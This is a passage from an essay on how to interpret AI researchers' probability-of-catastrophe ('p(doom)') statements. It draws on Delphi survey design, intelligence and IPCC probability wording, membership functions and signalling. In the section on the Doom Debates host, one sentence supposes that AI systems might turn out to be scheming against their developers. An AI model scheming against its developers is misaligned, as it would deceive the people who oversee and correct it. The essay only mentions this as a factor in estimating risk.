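The choice of categories may also have affected the MIT study in which 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts for a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds where participants see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own. For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, of which these are two:

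| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | at most minor injuries | under $10,000 |
| Minor | moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | over a million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The published probabilities are averages over the experts who rated each risk. The highest, for AI with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5%. Someone with no opinion who spread the points evenly would put 20% on every level, including the catastrophic one.

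People often start from an even spread over whatever categories a question offers and then adjust too little for what they know. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, who study judgement and decisions, investigated this tendency, known as partition dependence because the answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. A simple formula captures it. With n categories and a pull of strength w towards the even spread,

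answer = w × 1/n + (1 − w) × belief

Suppose someone believes a catastrophe has a 2% chance, and w is 30%. They would answer 16.4% if the only options were "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", 7.4% if there were five levels, and 4.4% if there were ten.

The study's own numbers limit how strong the pull could have been. When experts assumed that governments and companies take pragmatic measures, their average for catastrophe from competition between AI developers was only 7%. With five levels, any w above 35% would have produced a higher answer than that, even from experts who believed the chance was zero. If w was 35% for every risk, the averages for the scenario without extra measures imply these beliefs:

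| Risk | Panel average | Implied belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 14.8% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% |
| A risk exactly at the 10% line | 10% | 4.6% |

Partition dependence could therefore explain why some of the 18 risks are above 10%. It explains the 21.5% poorly, because that figure already exceeds the even share and correcting for the pull raises it slightly. This correction assumes that the pull was equally strong for every risk, but it may have been stronger for dangerous capabilities, where experts have little past data.

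The experts clearly didn't spread their points evenly. An even spread would give an average severity of 3 out of 5, but their average for dangerous capabilities was 3.49. Their average chance of catastrophe from that risk also fell to 12% when they assumed pragmatic measures, whereas someone with no opinion would have no reason to change their answer.

The study can't rule out partition dependence, though, because every expert used the same five levels. Testing for it would require giving some experts a different scale, such as one that merges the bottom two levels or splits the catastrophic level at 100 million deaths. The later rounds don't solve the problem, since people who share a bias can reinforce it in each other. The confidence interval for the 21.5% figure (16.9% to 26.4%) doesn't account for this kind of error either.

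Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line. In a pilot test, the catastrophic level started at $10 billion, but they had raised it to $100 billion for the main survey because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. A $50 billion loss therefore fell between two levels, and each expert had to decide where to put it.

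### A range that won't narrow

Rough reporting can explain a range that shrinks when the speaker gets a clearer question and more time. But suppose an interviewer gives Leike one event, one date, an afternoon to think and a line to mark, and he still answers "10 to 90%". Random error would make his number vary from day to day, but it wouldn't stop him from giving one. Rounding doesn't explain his answer either if the interviewer has asked him not to round. In the dementia survey, most of the people who gave ranges did so in reply to a request not to round.

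Leike might have a credence that he can't find by introspection. His choices between survival tickets and coin tickets could be some evidence of it, but not if he stays undecided when one prize goes up slightly. Anyone who still insists that he has a hidden credence would have to explain how it affects anything he says or does.

"More than 10%" is also difficult to interpret this way, because rounding and random error spread reports out on both sides of a number, and Hubinger gave only a lower bound. If his credence is 15% or 40%, "more than 5%" and "more than 1%" would have been just as true, and the measurement model doesn't explain why he chose 10%.

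## How people turn vague words and ranges into numbers

Readers of Hubinger's post had to turn "more than 10%" into a number they could use, which may not have been the number he had in mind. Psychologists have studied this kind of gap for decades, mostly with words such as "likely", by comparing the number a speaker means with the number a listener infers.

### Kent's table of odds

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds he meant. Kent (1964) recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed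 to the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings of such phrases. They started with eleven, decided that the distinctions were too fine, and settled on five:

| Phrase | Probability | Range covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 | 87 to 99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take 12 | 63 to 87% |
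| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 | 40 to 60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | 20 to 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 | 2 to 12% |

Nothing in the table covers 12 to 20%, so it has no phrase for most of Hinton's "10 to 20%".

Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose chances nobody could estimate, and accepted "conceivable" as a synonym. He wanted writers to stop attaching adjectives to "possible". Under his scheme, neither Hinton's "not inconceivable" nor Altman's "greater than zero" would express odds. But he admitted that in ordinary speech "possible" often means a low probability, below 40, 30 or 20%.

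Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the table gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up on making it official. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, then surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials to see how far they agreed without it. For "probably", 90% of the analysts chose a number within 10 points of 75%. For "serious possibility", only 49% came within 10 points of the most common answer, and the answers ranged from about 25% to 95%. The officials tended to give strong phrases lower numbers than the analysts did. Their most common answer for "highly likely" was 80%, while the analysts' was 90%.

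If somebody answered with a range, Wark recorded its mean. He mentions that Kent's own range for "possible" was 10 to 90%, which Wark would have recorded as 50%. Leike gave the same range for AI catastrophe. If he meant what Kent meant by "possible", he was declining to give odds, and using the midpoint would misrepresent his answer as an estimate of 50%.

### A curve for each phrase

Even one person may use a phrase for a range of probabilities, which a single number doesn't show. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) therefore gave each phrase a membership function, a curve showing how well each probability fits the phrase. Participants saw pairs of probabilities, drawn as spinners, and judged which fitted the phrase better and by how much. *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten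 and Cox, 1987) compared this method with asking people to rate how well each probability fits, which is quicker and gives similar curves.

The rating method has four steps:

1. Show the person a phrase and a list of probabilities, such as 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100%.
2. Ask how well each probability fits the phrase, from 0 ("not at all") to 1 ("absolutely").
3. Join the ratings to make a curve.
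4. Calculate the curve's peak, average and spread.

Suppose a listener rates "a real chance" like this, with 0 for every other probability:

| Probability | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fit | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The peak is 30%. To get the average, multiply each probability by its fit, add up the results and divide by the total fit:

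(0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 + 1 × 30 + 0.8 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 60) / 3.2 = 34%

The spread, calculated like a standard deviation with the fits as weights, is about 13 percentage points. The phrase fits everything from 10 to 60% at least slightly, but only 20, 30 and 40% have a fit above 0.5.

Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, stress that such a curve isn't a probability distribution, and the fits here add up to 3.2 rather than 1. Lyon's curves for vague credences aren't probability distributions either, though they describe a belief rather than a phrase.

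The curve alone isn't enough to infer an expert's credence from a phrase, because the inference also depends on how common each credence is among experts. Suppose every expert has a credence of either 5% or 15%, and that experts at 5% say "a real chance" 10% of the time, while those at 15% say it 30% of the time. If the two credences are equally common, an expert who uses the phrase is three times as likely to be at 15% as at 5%. But if three times as many experts are at 5%, the two credences are equally likely, even though the phrase fits 15% just as well as before.

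Researchers often average many people's curves, and the result can be much wider than any one person's curve. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, 2015) collected ratings from 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and compared them with ratings from 27 British analysts. The peaks for "likely" averaged 73% in Canada and 74% in Britain. The peaks for "remote chance" averaged 28% in Canada and 17% in Britain, and the Canadian peaks had a standard deviation of 31.5 points. Even professionals disagree widely about phrases for low probabilities, the range where many experts put AI catastrophe.

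### Whether "10 to 20%" has hard limits

The same method works for a numerical range. Here are three curves that a listener might draw for Hinton's "10 to 20%":

| Probability | Hard limits | Triangle | Soft limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 15% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ho and colleagues drew triangles when they had only a lowest, a highest and a best estimate from each person. A triangle is a poor choice for Hinton because 10% would not fit his range at all, and he has called 10% a reasonable estimate. The average is 15% for the first two curves and 16.4% for the third, so the choice of curve barely affects a listener who wants one number. But it does affect whether Hinton would contradict himself if he said 25% next month.

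*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) gives some evidence about how listeners treat the ends of a range. In its experiment, 1,202 Canadians and Americans read a fictional intelligence assessment about a thousand displaced civilians. Some people saw only a range, either "10% - 40%" or "60% - 90%", and gave their best estimate of the probability the analyst was conveying. About 31% of this group answered outside the range.

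That suggests listeners treat the limits as soft, but some of it is probably carelessness, since about 19% of all participants gave a best estimate outside the lowest and highest values they had chosen themselves. The result only shows how listeners interpret a range, so Hinton might still have meant his limits strictly.

### The climate panel's phrases

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gave its phrases fixed meanings, roughly as Kent had wanted, and printed them in a table in its reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people from the University of Illinois community what probabilities the IPCC's authors meant in 13 sentences. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the table, and the rest saw a numerical range beside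 each phrase.

| Phrase | Panel's meaning | Median without numbers in the text | Median with numbers in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the numbers, readers' answers shifted towards 50%, much more for "very unlikely" than for "very likely". In log-odds, the median answer was 0.4 short of the panel's limit for "very likely" and 1.5 short for "very unlikely". The typical reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Printing the numbers helped, but readers still typically put "very unlikely" well above 10%.

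A larger study repeated this in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses to eight sentences. In every sample, people's answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Readers who saw only the words but could consult the table matched the panel's meaning 27% of the time. Putting numbers beside the words raised this to 40%. The improvement was greatest for the extreme phrases, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely".

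According to a Fordham University press release, the vast majority of readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%. The public's mean for "very unlikely" was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). That mean could be so high partly because some people took the sentence to mean its opposite. If 70% of readers answered 20% and the other 30% answered 90%, the mean would also be 41%. The Illinois medians are less sensitive to such mistakes but also show a strong pull.

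Most answers didn't match the panel's numbers even when the text included them. One of the researchers blamed readers' opinions about the climate, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. A reader who thinks the panel exaggerates might report their own probability instead of the panel's. But the Illinois study found no consistent link between people's attitudes and their answers, so opinions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

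Another remedy is to base the definitions on how readers already understand the phrases. Ho and colleagues used the membership functions of over 300 Americans to find the probabilities at which one phrase starts to fit better than the next. The resulting ranges were 0 to 15% for "very unlikely", 15 to 40% for "unlikely", 40 to 75% for "likely", and 75 to 100% for "very likely". About 40 to 50% of British and Australian answers fell inside these ranges, compared with about 25% for the panel's. The new definitions had an unfair advantage because their ranges for the extreme phrases are wider, but the readers had the panel's table in front of them and had never seen the new one.

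### Words, numbers or both

These studies can't show whether the words beside the numbers help, because no participants saw the numbers alone. Mandel and Irwin added a numbers-only condition and used NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10 to 40% and "likely" means 60 to 90%.

| What people saw | Best estimate inside the intended range | Answered exactly 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word | 40% | 23% |
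| Word and range | 69% | 5.5% |
| Range | 69% | 2.6% |

Among people who saw only a word, the median answer was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", although they had read NATO's scale moments earlier. Many of them seem to have given up on finding a number. About 11% answered 50% and also gave 50% as both the lowest and highest possible value, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. If they answered 50% because they had no number in mind, their ranges didn't show it. Similarly, people who answered 50% in the dementia survey gave ranges no wider than anyone else's.

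Mandel and Irwin conclude that organisations could drop the words and use only ranges, whereas Budescu recommends using both. Adding a word to the range made no significant difference to accuracy, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Some of the remaining errors may come from the scenario's wording. The analyst forecast that "half of these civilians" would survive or die, which could mean exactly half or at least half.

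Printing a scale's range next to a word creates a further problem, because a reader could easily mistake the range for the analyst's own uncertainty. In "likely (60 to 90%)", the range defines the word, and the analyst may privately be quite sure of 80%. Hinton's "10 to 20%" doesn't have this problem, because his limits didn't come from a scale.

People also combine words differently from numbers. *Combining Probability Forecasts* reports that people who hear "60%" from two forecasters tend to estimate 60%, while people who hear "likely" from both tend to conclude that the event is very likely. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* that negative terms such as "unlikely" are a bad choice for low probabilities because of their connotations.

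### The price of a wide range

A wide range is more likely to contain the truth than a narrow one, but it tells the listener less. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster studied this trade-off in the 1990s, and Mandel and Irwin cite them for the finding that people value an estimate for both its accuracy and its informativeness. A simple penalty that combines the two is

distance from the truth to the midpoint / width + ln(width)

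Suppose 25,000 people attend a protest. One observer guesses 20,000 to 24,000 and another guesses 10,000 to 50,000. Each guess's penalty is the distance from its midpoint to the true number, divided by the width of the range, plus the natural log of the width. Counting in thousands, the narrow guess gets 3/4 + ln 4 = 2.1 and the wide guess gets 5/40 + ln 40 = 3.8. The narrow guess has the lower penalty even though its range doesn't include the true number. If 35,000 people had attended, the narrow guess's penalty would have been 4.6, and the wide guess's would still have been 3.8.

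Listeners who judge AI experts in this way can see how wide a range is but can't check its accuracy, because p(doom) has no true value that anyone can look up. "10 to 12%" will therefore seem better to them than "5 to 50%", even if the evidence doesn't justify the precision, so experts who want to be taken seriously have a reason to narrow their ranges. This is a prediction from the trade-off, and it could be wrong if listeners think a wide range is more honest.

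People notice how wide a range is. In the Illinois study, showing people narrower ranges instead of the panel's full ones cut the average range they gave for "very likely" from 23 points to 11. It is harder to predict which part of a range people will think more likely. Mandel and Irwin report that this depends partly on people's worldviews, and that giving a best estimate along with the range reduces the differences. A worried reader given only Aaronson's "5 to 50%" could settle near 50%, and a sceptical one near 5%.

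Budescu and Wallsten assume, without testing it directly, that people keep a vague opinion vague until a task requires them to narrow it, perhaps to a single point. If so, someone who reads "10 to 20%" in a newspaper may never choose a number, but someone deciding how much to spend on AI safety will have to, and the number they choose may depend on the decision.

### From climate reports to AI experts

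The finding that applies best to AI forecasts is that people read different numbers into the same words and assume everyone else reads them as they do. This happened even to Kent's own board, so expertise doesn't prevent it. People probably also interpret verbal forecasts about AI as closer to 50% than the speaker meant. "Very unlikely" would then sound more alarming than intended and "almost certain" less alarming, so AI researchers would appear to disagree less than they do.

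The climate panel publishes a definition of "very unlikely", so researchers can measure how far readers' interpretations differ from it. LeCun has published no such definition for "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A listener who thinks nuclear war has a 10% chance may take him to mean 1%, while one who thinks it has a 1% chance may take him to mean 0.1%. AI experts also choose their own words, often in conversation, whereas the panel's reports use a fixed list of terms.

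The event being described may also affect the number people give. In the Illinois study, readers gave "likely" higher numbers in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level, possibly because the first event is less well defined, though the sentences differed in several ways. If vagueness was the reason, people could also read a higher probability into "likely" when the event is "doom". *Lost in translation*, a comparison of how British and Chinese readers interpret the panel's phrases, describes evidence that people read higher probabilities into such phrases when the outcome is worse. However, none of the outcomes in the panel's sentences was as bad as extinction.

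Budescu and Wallsten call a precise probability of a vague event meaningless. That seems too strict for Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". If he had a definite set of outcomes in mind, the number is meaningful and he just didn't say which outcomes it covers. If he didn't, his statement is too imprecise for a listener to recover an exact number from it.

To measure the gap for AI experts, researchers would need a study of the experts' own statements:

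1. Fix an event and a date, such as AI killing more than half of humanity by 2050.
2. Ask experts to describe its probability as they would to a journalist, then ask for a best estimate and a lowest and highest value. Half should give the best estimate first, in case the order matters.
3. Have the experts rate how well their own statement fits a series of probabilities.
4. Give the statements to journalists, officials and members of the public, and ask them for the same numbers and ratings.
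5. Repeat the questions a month later, to see how much the answers vary by chance.

The ratings would need to cover many values near zero, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 2 and 5%. A list that goes up in steps of ten has nothing between 0 and 10%, and Budescu and Wallsten suspect that missing values near the ends made some of their curves appear to have no peak. A second group should get the word "doom" without a definition, which would show how much of the gap comes from people understanding the event differently.

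The study could be fairly small. If the gap between what speakers mean and what listeners hear has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds across experts, 100 experts would be enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.2, which is the difference between 10% and 12%.

This study would measure what experts mean, but checking whether they are right would take a separate test on smaller AI incidents with known outcomes. The study would also have to let experts decline to give a best estimate, because otherwise someone with a credal set from 10 to 90% might write down 50% just to complete the form.

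## A range as an expression of attitude

If Leike won't name a number even for a precisely defined event, he may never have meant to estimate one. "10 to 90%" could be his way of telling people to take the risk seriously and to distrust anyone who sounds sure. People make three different claims of this sort about p(doom) figures:

1. The speaker has no belief about the probability and is only voicing a feeling, such as alarm.
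2. The speaker has a belief about the probability and is also recommending something.
3. The number's main use is to show which group the speaker belongs to.

Only the first claim would make the number useless as evidence of what the speaker believes. Football fans wear scarves to show which team they support, and many also believe their team will win.

Hinton came close to the first claim with his remark about the car that might roll over. But the comparison works only if 10% is a probability, since people would still get into a car with a one-in-a-billion chance of rolling over. He also called 1% silly, which would be odd if the number expressed only alarm. He seems to have a rough belief about the risk and to want people to act on it.

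### Two phrases for one probability

In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) recalls a puzzle he presented in 1987. One forecaster says it is possible that the oil price will reach $20 in October, and another says it is not quite certain. Two-thirds of the people he asked thought the second had the higher probability in mind. When he told another group that the price did reach $20 and asked who had been more right, two-thirds chose the forecaster who had said "possible".

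Probability phrases have a property Teigen calls directionality. "Possible" and "a chance" draw attention to the event happening, while "not certain" and "doubtful" draw attention to it not happening. He and his colleague Wibecke Brun tested for this by asking people to finish sentences. After "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because", people write about growing demand. After "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because", they write about new oil fields.

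Directionality affects advice even when the probability stays the same. Teigen and Brun described a migraine patient who was considering a controversial treatment. Nearly everyone who read that there was "some possibility" it would help recommended it. Only a third of those who read that this was "quite uncertain" did, although people took both phrases to mean about 30 to 35%. Among people who saw only a number, 58% recommended it.

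Numerical ranges can also direct people's attention towards a possible outcome. Juanchich and colleagues told people in Britain that the UN climate panel had given a "10–33% probability" of global warming reaching 3 °C, and 79% said this drew their attention to the possibility that it would. Among people told it was "unlikely", 34% said the same. Yet the two groups were about equally concerned. In a later experiment, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely", so drawing attention to a danger sometimes worries people more.

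### "More than 10%"

A single bound also has a direction. If the chance of something is 60%, both "more than 50%" and "less than 70%" are true. *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance* (Hohle and Teigen, 2018) reports three experiments with climate forecasts of this kind. People explained "more than" statements with reasons why the event might happen, and "less than" statements more often with reasons why it might not. They also inferred what the forecaster expected and whether the probability was rising or falling.

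If this carries over to AI, someone with a credence of 15% in extinction could choose between several true statements with different effects:

| Statement | Draws attention to |
| --- | --- |
| "There's a more than 10% chance of extinction" | extinction |
| "There's a less than 20% chance of extinction" | survival |
| "There's at least an 80% chance that humanity survives" | survival |
| "It's not certain that humanity survives" | extinction |

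Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a warning as well as an estimate. He may have chosen 10% because he thinks a risk that large already requires action. If so, his message didn't depend on how far above 10% his credence was. This would explain both the number and the missing upper limit, which rounding and random error couldn't.

The bound is still evidence about his credence. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect speakers to be as informative as the conversation requires. Someone at 60% would normally say "more than 50%", so "more than 10%" suggests a credence not far above 10%. 15% is therefore a better guess than 55%, the midpoint of the range. That guess is less reliable if he chose a low bound that his colleagues could also accept.

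"More than" is a weak clue to Hubinger's attitude, though, because it is an ordinary way to give a rough number, and writers use it far more often than "less than". "Less than 20%" would have been a stronger clue.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested how well words and numbers convey advice. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 participants, a fictional financial adviser forecast a stock's performance without saying whether to buy it, and participants imagined acting on the forecast. Some read that the stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, and others that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so (25% in the second experiment).

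People found the adviser who had said "unlikely" less credible than the one who had given a number if the stock then rose, and more credible if it fell. For high probabilities, it made no difference whether the adviser used words or numbers, presumably because "likely" and "70%" both sound like advice to buy. People judged the adviser mostly by whether the implied advice had turned out well. Once Collins and Mandel accounted for this, the forecast's numerical accuracy had almost no further effect on credibility.

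In the second experiment, participants also rated how clearly the forecast conveyed a probability and a recommendation. Words conveyed the recommendation more clearly than the probability, and numbers did the reverse. People translated "unlikely" as 48% on average, yet they still read it as fairly clear advice against buying.

Some listeners may therefore take a low number like Hubinger's as a reason to stop building AI, while others take it to mean that humanity will probably be fine. Collins and Mandel suggest that experts should use numbers for forecasts and arguments for advice. However, their stock forecasts were about a small chance of a gain, and a small chance of extinction probably sounds more like advice.

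Most of these experiments measured what listeners infer, which may not be what the speaker intended. There is also some evidence about speakers. When researchers asked people to describe changes in rainfall caused by climate change, those who considered the change more severe chose wording that expressed more worry. None of this suggests that speakers have no belief about the probability. Their wording conveys a recommendation as well as a probability, and listeners can usually infer something about both.

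### Expressing a probability without reporting one

Some philosophers think that "probably" expresses a state of mind and doesn't report one. This may sound like the claim that speakers have no belief about the probability, but it is quite different. Compare two things somebody might ask you to suppose:

- "Suppose AI will kill everybody, and I think it probably won't."
- "Suppose AI will kill everybody, and it probably won't."

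The sentence with "I think" is easy to suppose because the speaker could be wrong, but without "I think" it sounds contradictory. If "probably" only reported the speaker's confidence, both sentences should be equally easy to suppose. Seth Yalcin uses examples like these to argue that "it probably won't" expresses the speaker's confidence rather than describing it, much as "it's raining" expresses a belief about the weather without mentioning the person who holds it.

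Numerical probabilities fit this view well. Sarah Moss's *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) treats the content of a probability statement as a set of probability functions. "There's a more than 10% chance of extinction by 2036" corresponds to all the functions that assign extinction by 2036 a probability above 10%, and accepting the statement means having a credence in that range. Someone at 15% or 60% can accept it, but someone at 5% can't. Nobody can consistently accept both this statement and "there's a less than 5% chance of extinction by 2050". The statement constrains belief, so it is meaningful even if it doesn't describe any fact about the world or the speaker.

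Moss's sets have the same mathematical form as credal sets, but each one contains every precise belief state that fits a statement, not the beliefs of a single person. Hubinger could therefore have a sharp credence of 15%, sincerely say "more than 10%", and gladly pay $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if humanity survives.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* also says that p(doom) isn't a statement about the world, but concludes that it therefore tells us nothing about the world. It argues that a subjective probability only has to fit the speaker's other probabilities, so it can't be wrong about the world. The conclusion doesn't follow. A doctor who says "it's probably broken" is also expressing confidence, and the patient learns something about the bone because the doctor's confidence depends on what they saw and felt. P(doom) is likewise informative if researchers' confidence depends on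 relevant evidence. Whether it does is a question about AI researchers, which a theory of what "probably" means can't answer.

Taken literally, Hubinger's "I personally think" reports a belief. People who called the post marketing doubted that he believed the number he gave, but Hinton's reply was about the risk itself.

### P(doom) as a badge

Isaac King (2024) argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that "p(doom)" has become a shibboleth, a word that marks group membership. People who worry about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses it, and their opponents reply with the label "doomer". King adds that many people now give a high p(doom) to signal membership. He mentions a Twitter joke that a low one can get you excluded from the effective altruists' "cuddle pile".

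King calls the post "complete speculation" informed by many arguments on Twitter, so it is weak evidence of how common such signalling is. He doesn't think the probabilities are meaningless. He recommends naming the exact event when talking to people who understand probability, and using ordinary language with everyone else. One reader replied that believing AI might well kill everyone is a far stronger signal than using the term "p(doom)". If so, dropping the term wouldn't remove the signal.

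A number can also reflect the speaker's temperament. The LessWrong contributor who compared p(doom) to predicting a divorce imagines a gloomy man who starts at odds of 99 to 1 in favour of extinction, for no particular reason. He then learns about a promising alignment technique and moves to 9 to 1. His p(doom) is now 90%, which sounds like despair but mostly reflects his disposition. Asking what changed his mind would reveal that he had learned something reassuring enough to divide his odds by 11.

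*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) responds to Hubinger's post with a different complaint. Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, accepts that such numbers are sincere degrees of belief, but thinks most people hear "10%" from the head of a research team as an expert estimate based on data. He wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without giving a number. Going by Collins and Mandel's results, this might make the advice clearer, but readers would have to infer the researcher's degree of belief from words that people interpret very differently.

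Harford focuses on what people use forecasts for, such as making small talk, getting attention and building a reputation. He tells the story of an astrologer whom King Louis XI of France planned to execute. When the king asked the astrologer to predict when he himself would die, the astrologer answered that it would be three days before the king. He may not have believed this, but the answer saved his life because the king took it as a forecast. Harford calls the exchange of p(doom) figures a ritual and doubts that it is a good way to start serious conversations about AI.

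If an expert's probability of AI catastrophe changes sensibly when they are asked to assume different conditions, it expresses more than whose side they are on. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* thinks people who work on preventing an AI takeover should have models that yield a rough probability of one. For instance, the risk should depend on whether AI systems turn out to be scheming against their developers, and on whether the leading company is three years ahead of its rivals.

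### One bit of information

The host of the debate show Doom Debates regularly asks guests for their p(doom) and has defended the question. He agrees that if everyone's answer fell between 10% and 90%, arguing about 30% versus 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests reject that range, either by disputing the idea of giving a probability or by naming a figure such as 0.1%. He thinks the answer may provide only about one bit of information, but an important one, because people's policy views often follow from it.

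A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a third of guests fall outside the range, learning whether a guest is inside it yields

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.92 bits

So his estimate is about right for his show. In a group where 95% of people are inside the range, the answer gives only 0.29 bits of information, so there is little reason to ask the question.

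His best example, however, doesn't fit the yes-or-no version. He found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball much clearer once Tegmark said over 90% and Ball said under 0.1%. Both numbers are outside the range, so "inside or outside" would put the two opponents in the same category. The question needs at least three possible answers (below, inside and above), which can give up to 1.6 bits of information.

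If we know only that someone's probability of catastrophe is between 10 and 90%, we can still predict some of their choices. If they minimise expected losses, they will buy a precaution that costs less than 10% of the loss it prevents and skip one that costs more than 90%. We can't tell what they would do at prices in between, or whether they expect humanity to survive.

Someone's stated probability is an equally limited guide to which real policies they support. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Cutting AI Safety down to size* argues that a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is enough to justify seeking a pause in AI development, and that differences above that level seldom affect what to do. By this standard, everyone in the range should want a pause. But Amodei, who gives 25%, runs a company that builds the most advanced models. Whether someone supports a pause also depends on what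 they think its benefits and downsides would be.

The host may also have the order wrong in some cases, because people can pick a number to suit a policy they already favour. Researchers could ask a few hundred people about several policies, then test whether their p(doom) category helps predict their answers once their jobs and politics are taken into account. To learn whether the number affects policy views, they would have to test whether arguments that change people's p(doom) also change their policy views.

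Leike's "10 to 90%" happens to match the host's range exactly. It rules out very little as an estimate, but it fully answers the host's question because it places Leike among the people who take the danger seriously and aren't sure of the outcome.

### Reasons to say a high or a low number

People have questioned the motives behind p(doom) estimates for almost as long as the term has existed. Tim Tyler, who apparently coined it, warned in a 2010 comment against asking for a p(doom) from organisations that raise money to save the world, since they profit from a high answer. A frightening number also attracts attention, and it can make a company's product sound powerful.

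People also have reasons to give a low number. An employee may not want to alarm investors or invite regulation, and a researcher may not want to be called a doomer. One LessWrong user described safety researchers who seem cheerful and never mention the danger but who, when asked for their p(doom), say humanity is probably finished. Asking them corrects the overly optimistic impression they give. Another user complained that an essay against p(doom) listed only influences that could make people's numbers too high.

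Motives alone can't settle how to interpret an expert's estimate, because it is easy to find an incentive that explains any answer. Hinton usually gives 10 to 20%, although he reaches "more than 50%" on his own. If he only wanted to frighten people, he would presumably lead with the higher number. But a critic could reply that a moderate number is more persuasive, and a sympathiser could say he is softening his real view.

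The probabilities that experts state publicly can be unrepresentative even if nobody misreports their own. Suppose that 80 of 100 experts put the probability of catastrophe at 2% and the other 20 put it at 20%, for an average of 5.6%. If half of the more worried group speaks publicly but only a tenth of the less worried group does, the public hears ten estimates of 20% and eight of 2%, which average 12%. A gap between famous researchers' numbers and survey results therefore does not by itself show that anyone is exaggerating.

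An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would ask experts about the same event and date, telling a random half that their answers will appear under their names and the rest that they will be anonymous. Comparing the two halves would show whether publicity raises or lowers the numbers experts give. With 100 experts in each half and a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.6, which is enough to turn 10% into 17%.

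Comparing people's answers before and after they leave an AI company would be cheaper but harder to interpret, since people may leave because they changed their minds about the risk. Neither method would identify people who have sincerely come to believe what suits them, because they would give the same answer in private.

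## Which reading fits a given statement

An interviewer who hears "10 to 90%" could ask a follow-up question or two to help tell which of the three readings fits, because the speaker's answers should differ depending on the reading. The interviewer would first have to specify one event, one date and one set of conditions. Otherwise the range may only mean that the speaker has a different number for each definition of doom.

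### What each reading predicts

The simplest follow-up is to ask the speaker for a best guess. Someone who had one number in mind can give it. Someone with a credal set doesn't think any number in the set represents their belief better than the others, so they should decline or name one without attaching any importance to it. Someone expressing an attitude may pick whatever number conveys it. Someone with a second-order probability will probably give its mean, so this question won't distinguish them from someone who had one number in mind.

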